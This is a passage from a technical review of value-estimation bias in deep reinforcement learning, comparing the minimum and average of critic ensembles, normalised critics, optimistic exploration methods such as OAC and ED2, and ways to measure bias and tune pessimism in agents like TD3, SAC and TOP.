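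A second theorem shows that if the agent averages the targets from every possible set of m critics, the variance of the result is at most about m²/N times the variance for a single set, so it falls towards zero as N grows. With ten critics and m = 2, averaging over all pairs for a given next action is the same as sorting the predictions from lowest to highest and weighting them by 9/45, 8/45, 7/45 and so on, so the lowest gets a weight of 20% and the highest gets none. REDQ draws only one pair per update. Under the theorem's assumptions, each of its targets is therefore as noisy as if it had two critics, and the larger ensemble helps by averaging out noise over many updates and giving the actor a steadier estimate. A designer can use m to set the bias and N to reduce the noise, though the separation is only approximate in deep networks, where critics trained on the same targets share errors.

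In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested REDQ on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, with five runs each. REDQ reached a return of 5,000 on Ant after 153,000 steps, while SAC needed 771,000. On Humanoid the figures were 255,000 and 945,000. Much of this gain comes from making 20 times as many updates, but REDQ still did clearly better than SAC when SAC also made 20 updates per step. It also did clearly better than a version of REDQ whose target used the average of all ten critics.

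The average bias does not explain the difference, since averaging produced a bias slightly closer to zero than REDQ's on Ant. But REDQ's bias was nearly the same for all the states and actions its policy visited, while the bias under averaging varied much more. Only an uneven bias can change the ranking of actions. SAC with 20 updates had an uneven bias that also fluctuated during training, and it did worse than averaging on Ant and Humanoid.

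This is the best direct evidence for the minimum over the average in online control, but REDQ may have tested a weak form of averaging. All ten of its critics learned from the same batches, and Liang and colleagues found on Atari games that averaging helped much more when each network drew its own batches. REDQ's critics were also small networks without normalisation.

Further tests on Ant varied one part of REDQ at a time:

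- **Number of critics.** Results generally improved as N rose from 2 to 15, and five critics already made training much more stable.
- **Number drawn.** Two worked best overall. The tests included fractional values such as 1.5, for which the agent uses one critic in half of its updates and two in the other half. Drawing too many made the predictions so low that the agent learned poorly.
- **Minimum of the whole ensemble.** With more than three critics, predictions became very negative and training became unstable.
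- **Fixed pairs.** Dividing the critics into five permanent pairs and drawing one pair per update worked as well as drawing any two.
- **Average over all pairs.** This did worse than a random pair on Ant and Hopper, about as well on Humanoid and slightly better on Walker2d.
- **Updates per step.** REDQ kept improving up to 20. SAC improved slightly at 5 and 10 and became much worse at 20.

Taking the minimum of the whole ensemble had worked well in *Maxmin Q-learning*, on games with few actions. Chen and colleagues attribute their different result to their robots' continuous, high-dimensional actions, for which negative bias builds up quickly. Their result matches what Kuznetsov and colleagues found for SAC. Together, the two studies give little reason to take the minimum of more than two or three critics in online control.

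### What changed with normalised critics

Overestimation also comes from how networks generalise, so a designer can try to reduce it by changing the critic instead of the target. For example, layer normalisation shifts and rescales a hidden layer's outputs for each input to have an average of zero and a variance of one. Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weights by their largest amplification factor, which limits how much the layer can amplify its input. Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training. Some agents also reset their networks to random weights from time to time and retrain them on the stored data.

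In 2024, Nauman and colleagues compared such changes with the minimum. They started from SAC and defined three groups of modifications. The first group changed the target by taking the minimum or by using one of two rules that adjust β during training (covered in a later section). The second changed the critic network through layer normalisation, spectral normalisation or weight decay. The third, which included resets, was meant to keep networks able to learn. Choosing one option or none from each group gives 64 agents. On each of 14 tasks, they trained every agent ten times at 2 updates per step and ten times at 16, for nearly 18,000 runs in total. Half of the tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies mostly have to walk or run, and half from MetaWorld, where a robot arm manipulates objects.

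Agents generally did better without any correction to the target, especially if they used normalisation or resets. Layer and spectral normalisation reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to reduce it. Across runs, overestimation correlated with low returns more strongly than any other measure the study tracked, except in the two tasks with a simulated dog. So overestimation still mattered in these experiments, but taking the minimum was not the best way to reduce it.

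Results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. Nauman and colleagues conclude that the minimum is effective for locomotion in the DeepMind suite but considerably lowers performance in MetaWorld. Even in the DeepMind suite, it hurt performance on two locomotion tasks, Quadruped Run and Hopper Hop. Adding resets or layer normalisation made up for this on Quadruped Run, but nothing they tested did on Hopper Hop. On the dog tasks, agents with layer normalisation and resets did well whichever correction they used.

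*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) introduced BRO, a version of SAC built on these findings. Its critic has about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size. BRO combines layer normalisation with weight decay and resets, makes ten updates per step, and averages the critics' estimates in the target. On 40 difficult control tasks, it outperformed the best earlier methods, including one that plans with a learned model of the environment.

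BRO's ablations varied one component at a time, with ten runs per task. Bringing back the minimum was among the most damaging changes, along with shrinking the critic and making only one update per step. Averaging helped most early in training and with smaller critics. At 26 million parameters, neither averaging nor most of BRO's other components made much difference. The result therefore applies most clearly to normalised critics of moderate size. It also comes from an agent with a separate, optimistic policy for exploration, so it does not show how averaging would perform in an otherwise ordinary SAC agent.

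Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking policies for humanoid robots in thousands of simulations at once, using fast variants of SAC and TD3 called FastSAC and FastTD3. They report that averaging the critics' values worked better than taking the minimum for both algorithms, and they connect this with their use of layer normalisation. They plot this comparison only for FastSAC on one task, in which a Unitree G1 robot walks over rough terrain, so there is much less published evidence for FastTD3. The work still matters in practice because the same recipe produced FastSAC policies that ran on a real G1, including a dance that lasts more than two minutes.

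Other features of that recipe may also have made the minimum less useful. FastSAC's critics divide a fixed range of possible returns into bins and predict a probability for each, so their estimates cannot leave that range. For walking, Seo and colleagues lowered γ to 0.97. A constant error in every target then adds up to about 32 times its size, compared with 99 times at γ = 0.99, which reduces the harm from both overestimation and the minimum.

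Newer methods have not abandoned disagreement as a signal. BCPPO and CARE-VI, the 2026 algorithms described earlier, both still use it.

### Why normalisation could replace the minimum

A critic's last layer computes a weighted sum of the final hidden layer's outputs. If layer normalisation comes just before it, the vector of k hidden outputs has a length of at most √k, ignoring any scaling the network learns. For 256 units that limit is 16, so the critic's prediction, apart from a constant, cannot exceed 16 times the length of the weight vector for any action the actor proposes. Without normalisation there is no such limit, and predictions may keep rising as actions move away from the data.

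Normalisation limits how high predictions can go for actions the agent has never tried, though it doesn't make them correct. This limit restrains the loop in which the actor learns to choose overrated actions and their values feed into the next targets. The last layer's weights can still grow and raise the limit, but weight decay and resets counteract this growth.

The clearest evidence comes from the dog tasks, on which Nauman and colleagues trained BRO with three kinds of critic. All three agents used the average, so any difference came from the network. With BRO's own critic, the average prediction was 58 and the final return was 764, compared with 120,000 and 167 with an ordinary network. Rewards in these tasks are at most 1 per step, so the true discounted return cannot exceed 100 at γ = 0.99, and the ordinary critics had diverged despite the averaging.

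Once the predictions stay in a sensible range, there is less overestimation to remove, but taking the minimum still deducts half the gap between the critics from every target. Bootstrapping compounds this deduction. The deduction also varies between actions, which distorts their ranking, and it discourages the agent from trying actions on which the critics disagree, as the next section explains.

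Two results do not fit this explanation neatly. In the dog experiment, the third critic used spectral normalisation and kept its average prediction at 154, but its agent earned only 74, less than with the ordinary network. The critic's errors on its own training targets were enormous, so keeping predictions within bounds is not enough if the critic cannot learn. The second result is that the minimum did the most damage on MetaWorld's manipulation tasks, where layer normalisation worked poorly and spectral normalisation worked better. If the minimum were harmful only because layer normalisation had made it unnecessary, it should have hurt most where layer normalisation worked best. Some property of the manipulation tasks must also make the minimum harmful.

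The benchmarks also changed around the time of the switch to normalised critics. The tests of TD3, TQC and REDQ used one family of simulated robots, while the 2024 studies used the DeepMind suite, MetaWorld and a set of muscle-driven bodies. The change in tasks may therefore explain part of the apparent change in the best rule.

### Network, update ratio and task

For small critics without normalisation, the minimum of two is the safer starting point. The TD3 ablation shows how much such an agent can lose without protection from overestimation, and in REDQ's tests, averaging ten such critics gave less even estimates than taking the minimum of a random pair. With layer normalisation throughout the critic, the average is the better starting point, especially if the agent also uses weight decay and resets. The designer should still check that predictions stay below the highest reward per step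 divided by 1 − γ, since no true discounted return can exceed this limit (SAC's bonus for random choices raises it somewhat). Predictions above the limit mean that the critics have diverged, though critics that stay below it may still be inaccurate.

SAC applies the rule in two places, the critics' target and the actor's objective, so changing the rule means changing both. If the target uses the average but the actor still trains on the lower prediction, the actor continues to avoid actions on which the critics disagree. REDQ and TQC do the reverse, combining a cautious target with an actor that follows the average. TQC does this because its target is already cautious, and lowering the estimate again for the actor would count the caution twice.

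The update-to-data ratio alone does not settle the choice. REDQ's minimum of a random pair beat averaging at 20 updates per step, while BRO's average beat the minimum at ten, but their critics were very different. A high ratio mainly makes a poor combination fail sooner. An agent with small, unnormalised critics needs the larger ensemble and the random pair to make 20 updates per step. An agent with normalised critics can keep the average, but Nauman and colleagues found resets the most reliable addition at 16 updates. Using a larger critic may also take less computing time than raising the ratio when data is limited. In the BRO experiments, a critic with 26 million parameters and one update per step did considerably better than a small critic with 15 updates, in about a third of the time.

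For manipulation with a robot arm, the MetaWorld results favour dropping the minimum, and spectral normalisation works better there than layer normalisation. Locomotion is harder to generalise about. Pessimism did not help on HalfCheetah with either TD3 or TQC. Of TQC's five tasks, Hopper needed the most truncation, but on Hopper Hop, a DeepMind task with a similar one-legged robot, taking the minimum hurt performance even in agents with other forms of regularisation. The type of robot is therefore a poor guide to which rule to use, and a designer with an unfamiliar locomotion task should test both with several random seeds.

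The same caution applies to agents that learn from camera images. Nauman and colleagues added layer normalisation to an image-based agent and ran it three times per task. Its return fell from 173 to 88 on Acrobot Swingup and rose from 75 to 116 on Hopper Hop, and it still mostly failed to learn the humanoid tasks. The researchers did not vary the minimum in this test, but the mixed results give no reason to assume that normalisation makes the minimum unnecessary for image-based agents.

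## Keeping exploration alive under a pessimistic target

Taking the minimum lowers the value of actions on which the critics disagree, so the agent may avoid those actions and never collect the data that would show whether the low value was right. A designer can make the target less pessimistic, or keep the minimum in the target and use a more exploratory rule to choose actions during data collection.

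### One untried action

Suppose an agent has two actions available in a state. It has taken the first many times, and both critics value it at 1.0. It has never taken the second, which one critic values at 1.9 and the other at 0.7. Averaging these estimates gives 1.3, so the agent would try the second action, but taking the minimum gives 0.7, so it would stay with the first. It would then collect no data on the second action, so nothing would correct either critic, and it would make the same choice the next time.

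If the untried action is truly worth 1.5, the agent that tries it gains 0.5 on every later visit, or about 500 over a thousand visits. If the action is truly worth 0.2, the agent loses 0.8 on each trial until the critics learn better, or 16 over twenty trials. In a simulator, where mistakes do little harm, the action is usually worth trying. But if it makes a real robot fall and break, a single trial can lose more than the agent could ever gain, and taking the minimum protects against that. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) likewise say in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Decoupling Exploration and Utilization* that encouraging an agent to explore uncertain regions helps if those regions are valuable and wastes its time if they are not.

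Now suppose the critics value the untried action at 1.1 and 0.7. The average is 0.9, so an agent that uses the average declines it too. The agent tries it only under an optimistic rule, such as the mean plus one standard deviation, which gives 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The agent tries the action in the first case if the pessimism coefficient β is below 0.5, and in the second only if β is below −0.5. Averaging removes the penalty on disagreement between critics without encouraging the agent to try actions they disagree about.

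Real agents also add random noise to their actions, so they can try actions the actor wouldn't choose, but these are mostly nearby. TD3's exploration noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, on actions that typically range from −1 to 1. If an action is a single number, the noise shifts it by at least 0.3 in a given direction about once in 740 steps, and by at least 0.5 about once in 3.5 million. The actor can still reach a distant action in small steps if the predicted values rise all the way there, but it gets stuck if they dip in between.

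*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents the minimum as part of SAC and gives the usual defence that underestimation is less dangerous than overestimation because it may only slow the policy's improvement. But if the agent has no other reason to try an underestimated action, the delay can last longer than the training run.

### Dropping the minimum on Atari

*Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compared SAC's usual target, which takes the minimum of two critics, with a target built from a single critic. The experiments used a version of SAC that picks from a list of actions, such as the joystick moves of an Atari game, and tested both variants on Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man with three runs each. Predictions stayed below the true values with the minimum and were too high with a single critic, but the single-critic agent scored much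 better.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to exploration. This is plausible, but their evidence consists of scores and value estimates, which do not directly show that the agents without the minimum tried a wider range of actions.

They then built the target from the average of two critics and added Q-clip. Once a critic's prediction is more than 0.5 away from that of its slowly updated copy, moving it further towards the target no longer reduces its training loss. On Frostbite, the resulting predictions were too high early in training but later settled at the true values. The complete method also penalises sudden changes in how random the policy is. After 10 million steps on 20 games, it raised the mean score from 151% to 220% of a human player's and the median from 91% to 114%. In a separate test without the penalty, averaging with Q-clip beat the minimum in five of six games,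 but the test did not isolate the effect of averaging from that of Q-clip.

The results for individual games are more mixed. The complete method beat ordinary discrete SAC in 14 of the 20 games, tied in one and scored lower in five, including both games from the first experiment. It lost narrowly in Ms. Pac-Man, but in Frostbite it scored 646 against 4,806. The first experiment stopped after 2 million steps in Frostbite and 5 million in Ms. Pac-Man, so the minimum may have only delayed learning in these games. But the paper also has a learning curve in which averaging with Q-clip clearly wins on Frostbite over 10 million steps. The two Frostbite results are hard to reconcile, and with three runs per game, neither deserves much weight.

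More recent work also softens the target. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) uses a network design that already makes the agent's value estimates conservative, and warns that taking the minimum as well may make them too conservative. It therefore replaces the minimum with a weighted mix of the lower and higher predictions. For two critics, this is another way to set β. A weight of one half on the lower prediction gives the average, and a weight of three quarters gives β = 0.5, the value at which the agent in the first example is indifferent between its two actions.

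### Optimistic Actor-Critic

SAC and TD3 can learn from actions that a different policy chose, so an agent can train a cautious actor on cautious targets while a bolder behaviour policy collects the data. Ciosek and colleagues used this idea in Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC) in 2019, after identifying two faults in how SAC and TD3 explore.

Ciosek and colleagues called the first fault pessimistic underexploration. SAC's actor outputs the centre and spread of a normal distribution, from which the agent draws its action. Training moves the centre towards a peak in the lower of the two critics' predictions and narrows the spread, because the actions on either side have lower predicted values. If the peak is only an error in the critics, the agent samples actions too close to it to discover the error. SAC's bonus for random choices keeps the spread above zero, but it does not widen the spread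 where the critics are wrong. To check whether this happens in practice, they plotted the predictions at six randomly chosen states from SAC's training on Ant. One of the six showed the problem, so it does occur, but six states are too few to establish how common it is.

The second fault is directional uninformedness. A normal distribution is symmetric, so the agent samples actions equally often on both sides of its mean. But if the mean has been moving left for some time, the agent has already tried the actions on the right, so half of its new samples add little.

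OAC adds one calculation to SAC each time the agent acts:

1. It forms an upper bound on the action's value, the mean of the two critics plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
2. At the centre of the actor's distribution, it finds the direction in which this bound rises fastest.
3. It shifts the centre in that direction and keeps the spread the same. It stops when the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, reaches a limit δ.
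4. It draws the action from the shifted distribution and stores the result.

Suppose the higher of the two predictions rises to the left and the lower rises to the right. SAC's actor moves right, while OAC's behaviour policy shifts left, provided its upper bound is at least as high as the higher prediction. OAC still trains its critics towards the minimum, and its actor still follows a pessimistic estimate. A mistake in the upper bound can therefore affect the critics only through the data the agent collects, and those data help to correct the mistake.

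If μ and Σ are the centre and covariance of the actor's distribution and g is the slope of the upper bound, the new centre is

μ + √(2δ) Σg / √(gᵀΣg).

For an action that is a single number, this is a shift of √(2δ) standard deviations. The shift always goes to the full limit because the formula divides by the size of the slope. Disagreement between the critics affects the shift's direction but not its length in standard deviations, so as the critics come to agree, OAC explores less only to the extent that the actor's own spread shrinks.

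Ciosek and colleagues chose more extreme settings than the idea suggests. With one update per step, they shifted the behaviour policy 6.86 standard deviations from the actor's distribution, so the two barely overlapped. Their upper bound added 4.66 standard deviations to the critics' mean, and the actor's estimate subtracted 3.65, whereas taking the minimum subtracts one. For the untried action that the critics value at 1.9 and 0.7, the estimate is 4.1 for the behaviour policy and −0.9 for the actor.

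In the 2019 tests on five simulated robots, OAC did somewhat better than SAC on Ant, reached a very good final return on Hopper and matched SAC on Walker2d. The results on HalfCheetah varied too much to rank the methods. OAC's gain was clearest on Humanoid, which Ciosek and colleagues had not used for tuning. With four updates per step, OAC reached a return of 5,033 ± 147 and SAC 4,586 ± 117 (90% confidence intervals), and OAC took no extra computing time. When they used the lower bound instead of the upper one to direct the shift, performance fell on Humanoid but changed little or not at all elsewhere. So on most of the tasks, any gain from OAC came mainly from shifting towards higher predicted values rather than from optimism.

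When Tasdighi and colleagues ran OAC with its published settings in 2024, its average return was lower than SAC's on four of the same five robots, including Humanoid (5,390 against 5,503). Returns varied widely across their five runs, so this does not show that OAC is worse, but its earlier advantage did not reappear. Later work still uses the idea of shifting the behaviour policy. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, applies it under a limit on predicted safety cost.

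Other designs make the optimism fade. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives* (2026), the agent collects data by taking the action with the highest mean plus λ standard deviations, and λ falls with the episode number t as λ₀/(1 + t/λ_decay). If λ starts at 1 and the decay constant is 100 episodes, the agent would try the action valued at 1.1 and 0.7 at any time before episode 100, when λ reaches 0.5. If it had not met that state by then, it would go back to declining the action. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes its bonus from the errors of a separately trained ensemble instead of from the main critic. It updates only one member of that ensemble per step, so the computation per step is about double that of the underlying Double DQN agent. The paper suggests that actor-critic methods could use the same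 bonus but does not test them.

### Different caution for the target and the actor

OAC computes its behaviour policy with a formula. Tasdighi and colleagues' method, Utility Soft Actor-Critic (USAC), has a single actor that both collects the data and serves as the final policy. It uses one value of β for the critics' target and another for the actor's objective. Unlike TOP, it keeps its settings fixed during training.

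In 2024, they tried 15 combinations per task with three runs each, then tested the best one with five runs. The table converts their settings to β, where 1 means the minimum, 0 means the average and negative values mean optimism.

| Task | β in the target | β for the actor | Return | Return with the minimum in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | 2.8 | 5,158 | 5,139 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.25 | 0.41 | 11,736 | 11,024 |
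| Hopper | 1 | −0.41 | 3,442 | 3,194 |
| Humanoid | 1 | 1 | 5,602 | 5,602 |
| Walker2d | 1 | 0 | 4,530 | 4,525 |

An optimistic actor was best only on Hopper. A neutral actor was best on Walker2d, and some pessimism worked best on the other three tasks. Across the settings, returns were always lower with overestimation, but not necessarily with underestimation. Tasdighi and colleagues conclude that the target should be pessimistic and that the right setting for the actor depends on the task.

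The returns give only weak support for tuning the two settings separately. The largest gain over the minimum was 8%, on Hopper, and the gains on Ant and Walker2d were under 1%. With the minimum in both places, USAC uses the same estimates as SAC, yet its average return on Walker2d was 4,525, against 3,757 for the SAC baseline. Differences between implementations and random seeds can therefore be larger than any effect in the table. USAC also has only one actor. Making it optimistic may help it find useful actions, but the same actor supplies the next actions for the critics' targets and remains optimistic when training ends.

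*Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic* (Nauman and Cygan, 2025) separates these roles by training an optimistic actor and a pessimistic one. The optimistic actor takes all the actions during data collection. The pessimistic actor supplies the next action for the critics' target, which still uses the lower prediction. It is also the policy used for evaluation.

The optimistic actor maximises the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, minus a penalty on its KL divergence from the pessimistic actor. Since it is a full network, it can follow an upper bound of any shape, whereas OAC extrapolates from the slope at one point. The level of optimism also adjusts automatically. If the two actors are further apart than a chosen target, the multiple falls and the penalty grows, and the reverse happens if they are too close. The designer chooses a distance between the policies instead of a value of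 β, which would depend on the scale of the rewards.

Nauman and Cygan compared this method with several others, including SAC, TD3, OAC and TOP, on 30 locomotion and manipulation tasks, with ten runs each and the same network sizes. The method reached the best baseline's final performance in 60% of the steps and took about 15% more computing time than SAC. The gains were especially clear on MetaWorld, the manipulation benchmark where dropping the minimum had helped in earlier tests. An optimistic behaviour policy may therefore recover some of the performance lost by taking the minimum on such tasks.

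The method scored lower with only one actor or without the KL penalty that links the two. On 15 of the tasks, using the optimistic actor for everything gave only 8% of the full method's score at two updates per step and 17% at 16. Removing the KL penalty gave 42% and 77%. Nauman and Cygan think the penalty helps because an agent learns poorly from data collected by a very different policy. None of the seven variants they tested kept the second actor but removed its optimism, so some of the benefit may come simply from having a separate, noisier policy collect the data.

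Yang and colleagues also combined an optimistic actor with a pessimistic one in 2023, and reported improvements on four simulated robots and on 14 of 18 tasks in the DeepMind suite. Removing the penalty on disagreement is a separate choice from seeking disagreement out. BRO does both by using an averaged target and an optimistic exploration policy.

### Acting on one member of the ensemble

An agent can also explore by picking one member of its ensemble at random and acting for a whole episode as if that member were right. This approximates posterior sampling, a Bayesian method in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its probability given the data, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis.

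In the example, an agent that picks one of the two critics at random for each episode takes the untried action in half of its episodes. This is true whether the critics value the action at 1.9 and 0.7 or at 1.1 and 0.7, because in each case one critic values it above the familiar action's 1.0. If the action turns out to be poor, the critics learn this and the agent stops choosing it, so no one has to set a schedule for reducing exploration.

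*Continuous Control with Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients* (Januszewski, Olko and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called ED2 that is built on this principle. It has five actors, each with its own pair of critics trained with clipped double Q-learning. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one actor at random and follows it without adding noise. For evaluation, it averages the actions of all five.

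They compared ED2 with SUNRISE, an ensemble method that chooses the action with the highest mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. For a fair comparison, they rebuilt SUNRISE on the same base algorithm, a variant of TD3. The table gives median returns after 3 million steps on some tasks, with 30 runs for the standard tasks and seven for the others. In the delayed version, the agent receives its accumulated reward only every ten steps. In the sparse version, it earns nothing for moving forward until it has covered a certain distance.

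| Task | Single agent | SUNRISE (upper bound) | ED2 (one sampled member) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,507 | 771 | 6,862 |
| Humanoid | 6,456 | 5,738 | 7,307 |
| Ant, delayed reward | 4,216 | 1,486 | 3,611 |
| Humanoid, delayed reward | 770 | 1,129 | 3,823 |
| Humanoid, sparse reward | 5,433 | 5,225 | 7,438 |

ED2 beat SUNRISE, the upper-bound method, on all 12 tasks in the study, and beat the single agent on all but two, the delayed and sparse versions of Ant. SUNRISE also differs from ED2 in giving less weight to uncertain targets. Januszewski and colleagues therefore also tested ED2 with only its exploration rule changed, and the upper bound again did worse.

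Another variant shows how averaging itself can limit exploration. Each of the five actors proposed an action, and performance dropped significantly when the agent took the one with the highest average value across the ensemble. When the agent instead used one randomly chosen critic to select actions for the whole episode, the results were close to those of ordinary ED2.

The differences between ED2's members came mainly from the critics. Giving all the actors the same starting weights had little effect except on Humanoid, but training them all on a single critic badly hurt performance. Clipped double Q-learning was also necessary, and SUNRISE's weighting of uncertain targets could not replace it. ED2 is thus pessimistic within each pair of critics and explores through the differences between pairs.

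Keeping the pairs' targets separate may matter as much as the sampling. Suppose an action earns nothing immediately but leads to a state that two critics value at 1.9 and 0.7, and γ is 0.99. If both critics train towards the minimum, both learn a value of 0.69 for the action. Because they agree, adding their standard deviation to the mean gives the action no bonus, although its true value is as uncertain as before. If each critic trains on its own prediction, they learn 1.88 and 0.69, and the disagreement carries back to the earlier decision. OAC and the decoupled actor-critic both use a shared target, so their optimism can more easily lead them to an uncertain action nearby than to one several steps away. Each of ED2's pairs has its own target, so their disagreement can carry back. This may help explain ED2's large advantage on Humanoid with delayed rewards, although the study did not test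 it.

Januszewski and colleagues tested sampling against SUNRISE's upper bound, so their result does not show that sampling beats every kind of optimism. Unlike SUNRISE, the later decoupled actor-critic has a penalty that keeps the behaviour policy close to a separate pessimistic actor. Sampling also requires an actor and a pair of critics for every ensemble member, whereas the decoupled method adds one actor to an ordinary SAC agent.

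Theory does not answer this question for deep networks either. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that an agent with an optimistic critic can get within ε of the best return using a number of samples that grows roughly as 1/ε² if it reuses old data, and as 1/ε⁴ if it doesn't. The proof applies to problems where values are linear in known features, and to a critic that explores through random noise in its training updates. The paper leaves ensemble sampling and nonlinear approximators to future work.

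## Measuring the bias and adjusting the pessimism

In a simulator, the designer can check whether an agent's targets were too low or too high by comparing the critics' predictions with the returns the policy actually collects. A low return alone is not enough to tell, because either error can cause it. Several algorithms adjust β automatically during training, and they differ mainly in the signal they use to do so.

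### Comparing predictions with returns

The measurement takes five steps:

1. Freeze the networks and run the current policy for several episodes. It should choose actions the way the target does. SAC's critics predict the value of a policy that acts partly at random, so the designer should not switch the randomness off.
2. Work backwards through each episode to get the discounted return from every step, which is that step's reward plus γ times the return from the next step.
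3. Subtract this return from the critics' prediction for the same state and action. A positive error is an overestimate.
4. Divide each error by the average size of the returns, which makes results comparable between tasks and stages of training.
5. Record the mean and the standard deviation of these normalised errors, and repeat at regular intervals.

The standard deviation of a critic's error matters as much as the mean. Suppose returns average 100, and errors are divided by that average. A critic that is 10 too low everywhere has a mean error of −0.10 and a standard deviation of zero, and it ranks every action correctly. A critic that is 30 too high for half the actions and 30 too low for the rest has a mean error of zero and a standard deviation of 0.30, and it may rank many actions wrongly. Raising a pessimistic target until the mean error reaches zero may therefore not make the critic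 more accurate. On Ant, for example, averaging had a smaller mean error than REDQ, but its error varied more.

Part of the measured spread comes from randomness in the returns. If returns from the same state and action have a standard deviation of 20 and the critic's real errors have a standard deviation of 10, the measured spread is about 22. Restarting the simulator from each state 16 times and averaging the returns reduces it to about 11.

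Many benchmarks stop episodes at a time limit even though the task continues, so returns near the end omit rewards that the critics correctly predict. With steady rewards and γ = 0.99, a state needs about 460 more recorded steps before the omitted part falls below 1% of its value. *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* avoids this problem by multiplying the average reward per step by 1/(1 − γ), but this estimate also requires steady rewards. Suppose a robot takes 50 steps to stand up and then earns 1 per step for the rest of a 1,000-step episode. The true discounted value at the start is about 61, but the estimate is 95, so an accurate critic would look far too pessimistic.

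In SAC, the critics' predictions also include the bonus for random choices. To measure the bias, the designer must either add this bonus to the later rewards or remove it from the predictions, as Cetin and Celiktutan did. At γ = 0.99, a bonus that averages 0.05 per step raises the predictions by about 5.

It helps to measure the error of both the critics' average and the aggregated value used in the target. When all critics train on the same pessimistic target, their average already reflects the penalties subtracted in earlier updates. If that average is too low, subtracting another penalty increases the error. *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* concludes that pessimism is useful only while the critics overestimate.

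Measuring the bias frequently requires a lot of extra interaction with the environment, which is hard to get outside a simulator. Cetin and Celiktutan ran ten evaluation episodes after every 1,000 training steps. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, measuring takes ten times as much interaction as training.

### Signs of the wrong setting

With too little pessimism, the predicted values increasingly exceed the actual returns, and the returns may collapse as the actor learns to choose overestimated actions. If there is too much pessimism, the predictions fall below the returns and stay there, the critics' estimates still differ for actions the agent avoids, and the returns level off early.

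Too much pessimism can also show up as large differences between runs, because only some runs happen to find the reward. In 2023, Cetin and Celiktutan tested DrQ-v2, an image-based agent that uses the minimum, on a task where a cart must swing up a pole and earns reward only near the goal. Its average return was 503, with a standard deviation of 411 over five runs. When they replaced the minimum with a penalty that adjusts during training, the average rose to 837 and the standard deviation fell to 15.

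Other faults can produce each of these signs.

| Sign | Other possible causes | A check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions climb away from returns | Learning rate too high, critic without normalisation, overfitting to stored data | Lower the learning rate with β unchanged, and test the critics on fresh transitions |
| Predictions stay below returns | Code that treats a time limit as the end of the task, critics that lag behind an improving actor | Inspect targets at time limits, then freeze the actor and keep training the critics, which removes a lag |
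| Critics keep disagreeing | Too little data of any kind | See whether the disagreement is mostly about actions the agent avoids |
| Returns level off early | Too little exploration noise, networks that can no longer learn | Train new networks on the stored data |

To check for overfitting, *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* collects 5,000 fresh transitions for every 10,000 training steps. It divides the critics' average TD error (the gap between target and prediction) on the fresh transitions by their average TD error on the training data. A ratio near 1 means little overfitting. The published formula averages signed errors, which can cancel out, so squaring the errors first is safer.

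The most direct test of the rule is to save the agent when its returns plateau and continue training from there with several values of β, using several random seeds for each. If a lower β makes returns rise again, the target was too pessimistic. If no value of β makes a difference, the plateau probably has another cause.

### TOP chooses between two levels by return

In 2021, Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed adjusting the agent's pessimism according to its returns. Their method, TOP, treats the choice of β as a bandit problem, like a gambler's choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. At the start of each episode, the agent picks either β = 0, which uses the average of the critics' estimates, or β = 1, which subtracts 41% more from that average than taking the minimum of two critics would. It uses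 that β for every actor and critic update during the episode.

After the episode, TOP adds

η × (this episode's return − the previous episode's return) / p

to the weight w of the value it used. Here η is a step size and p is the probability with which the agent picked that value. The probability of picking each value next time is proportional to e^w. Suppose both values start at 50%, η is 0.1 and the return rises by 0.5. The weight grows by 0.1, and the probability of picking the same β again rises to 52.5%. If the return rose by 200 instead, the weight would grow by 40 and the agent would almost never try the other value, so the designer has to scale the returns sensibly.

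The signal is also noisy. An ordinary episode that follows a lucky one counts against the β used in it, even if that β was a good choice. Because both values of β train the same critics, the effects of one choice carry over into later episodes, where the other value may get the credit.

Moskovitz and colleagues added TOP to TD3, along with quantile critics, which predict a range of possible returns instead of only the average. They also tested each change separately. The table gives returns after a million steps, averaged over ten runs.

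| Task | TD3 | With quantile critics | With the bandit | With both (TOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,242 | 5,642 | 6,096 | 6,336 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 11,170 | 12,477 | 13,144 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,392 | 3,458 | 3,688 |
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,003 | 5,445 | 5,899 |
| Walker2d | 4,412 | 4,560 | 4,832 | 5,111 |

The bandit alone raised the return by 44% on Ant and 30% on HalfCheetah, but by only 1 or 2% on Humanoid and Hopper. After 100,000 steps, the full method improved on its base algorithm on all six tasks with camera images. On one of them, Reacher Easy, the quantile critics alone did just as well.

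These gains do not show that changing β during training is better than picking a good fixed value. Moskovitz and colleagues compared TOP with two fixed settings, the average and a pessimistic one, on two tasks. The average did better on HalfCheetah and the pessimistic setting did better on Hopper. TOP matched the better setting each time, so the designer did not have to find out which one suited the task.

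The bandit's choices also changed during training, becoming more optimistic on Humanoid and more pessimistic on Hopper. On Ant, they became more pessimistic until about halfway through training, then more optimistic.

### Learning β from the critics' own errors

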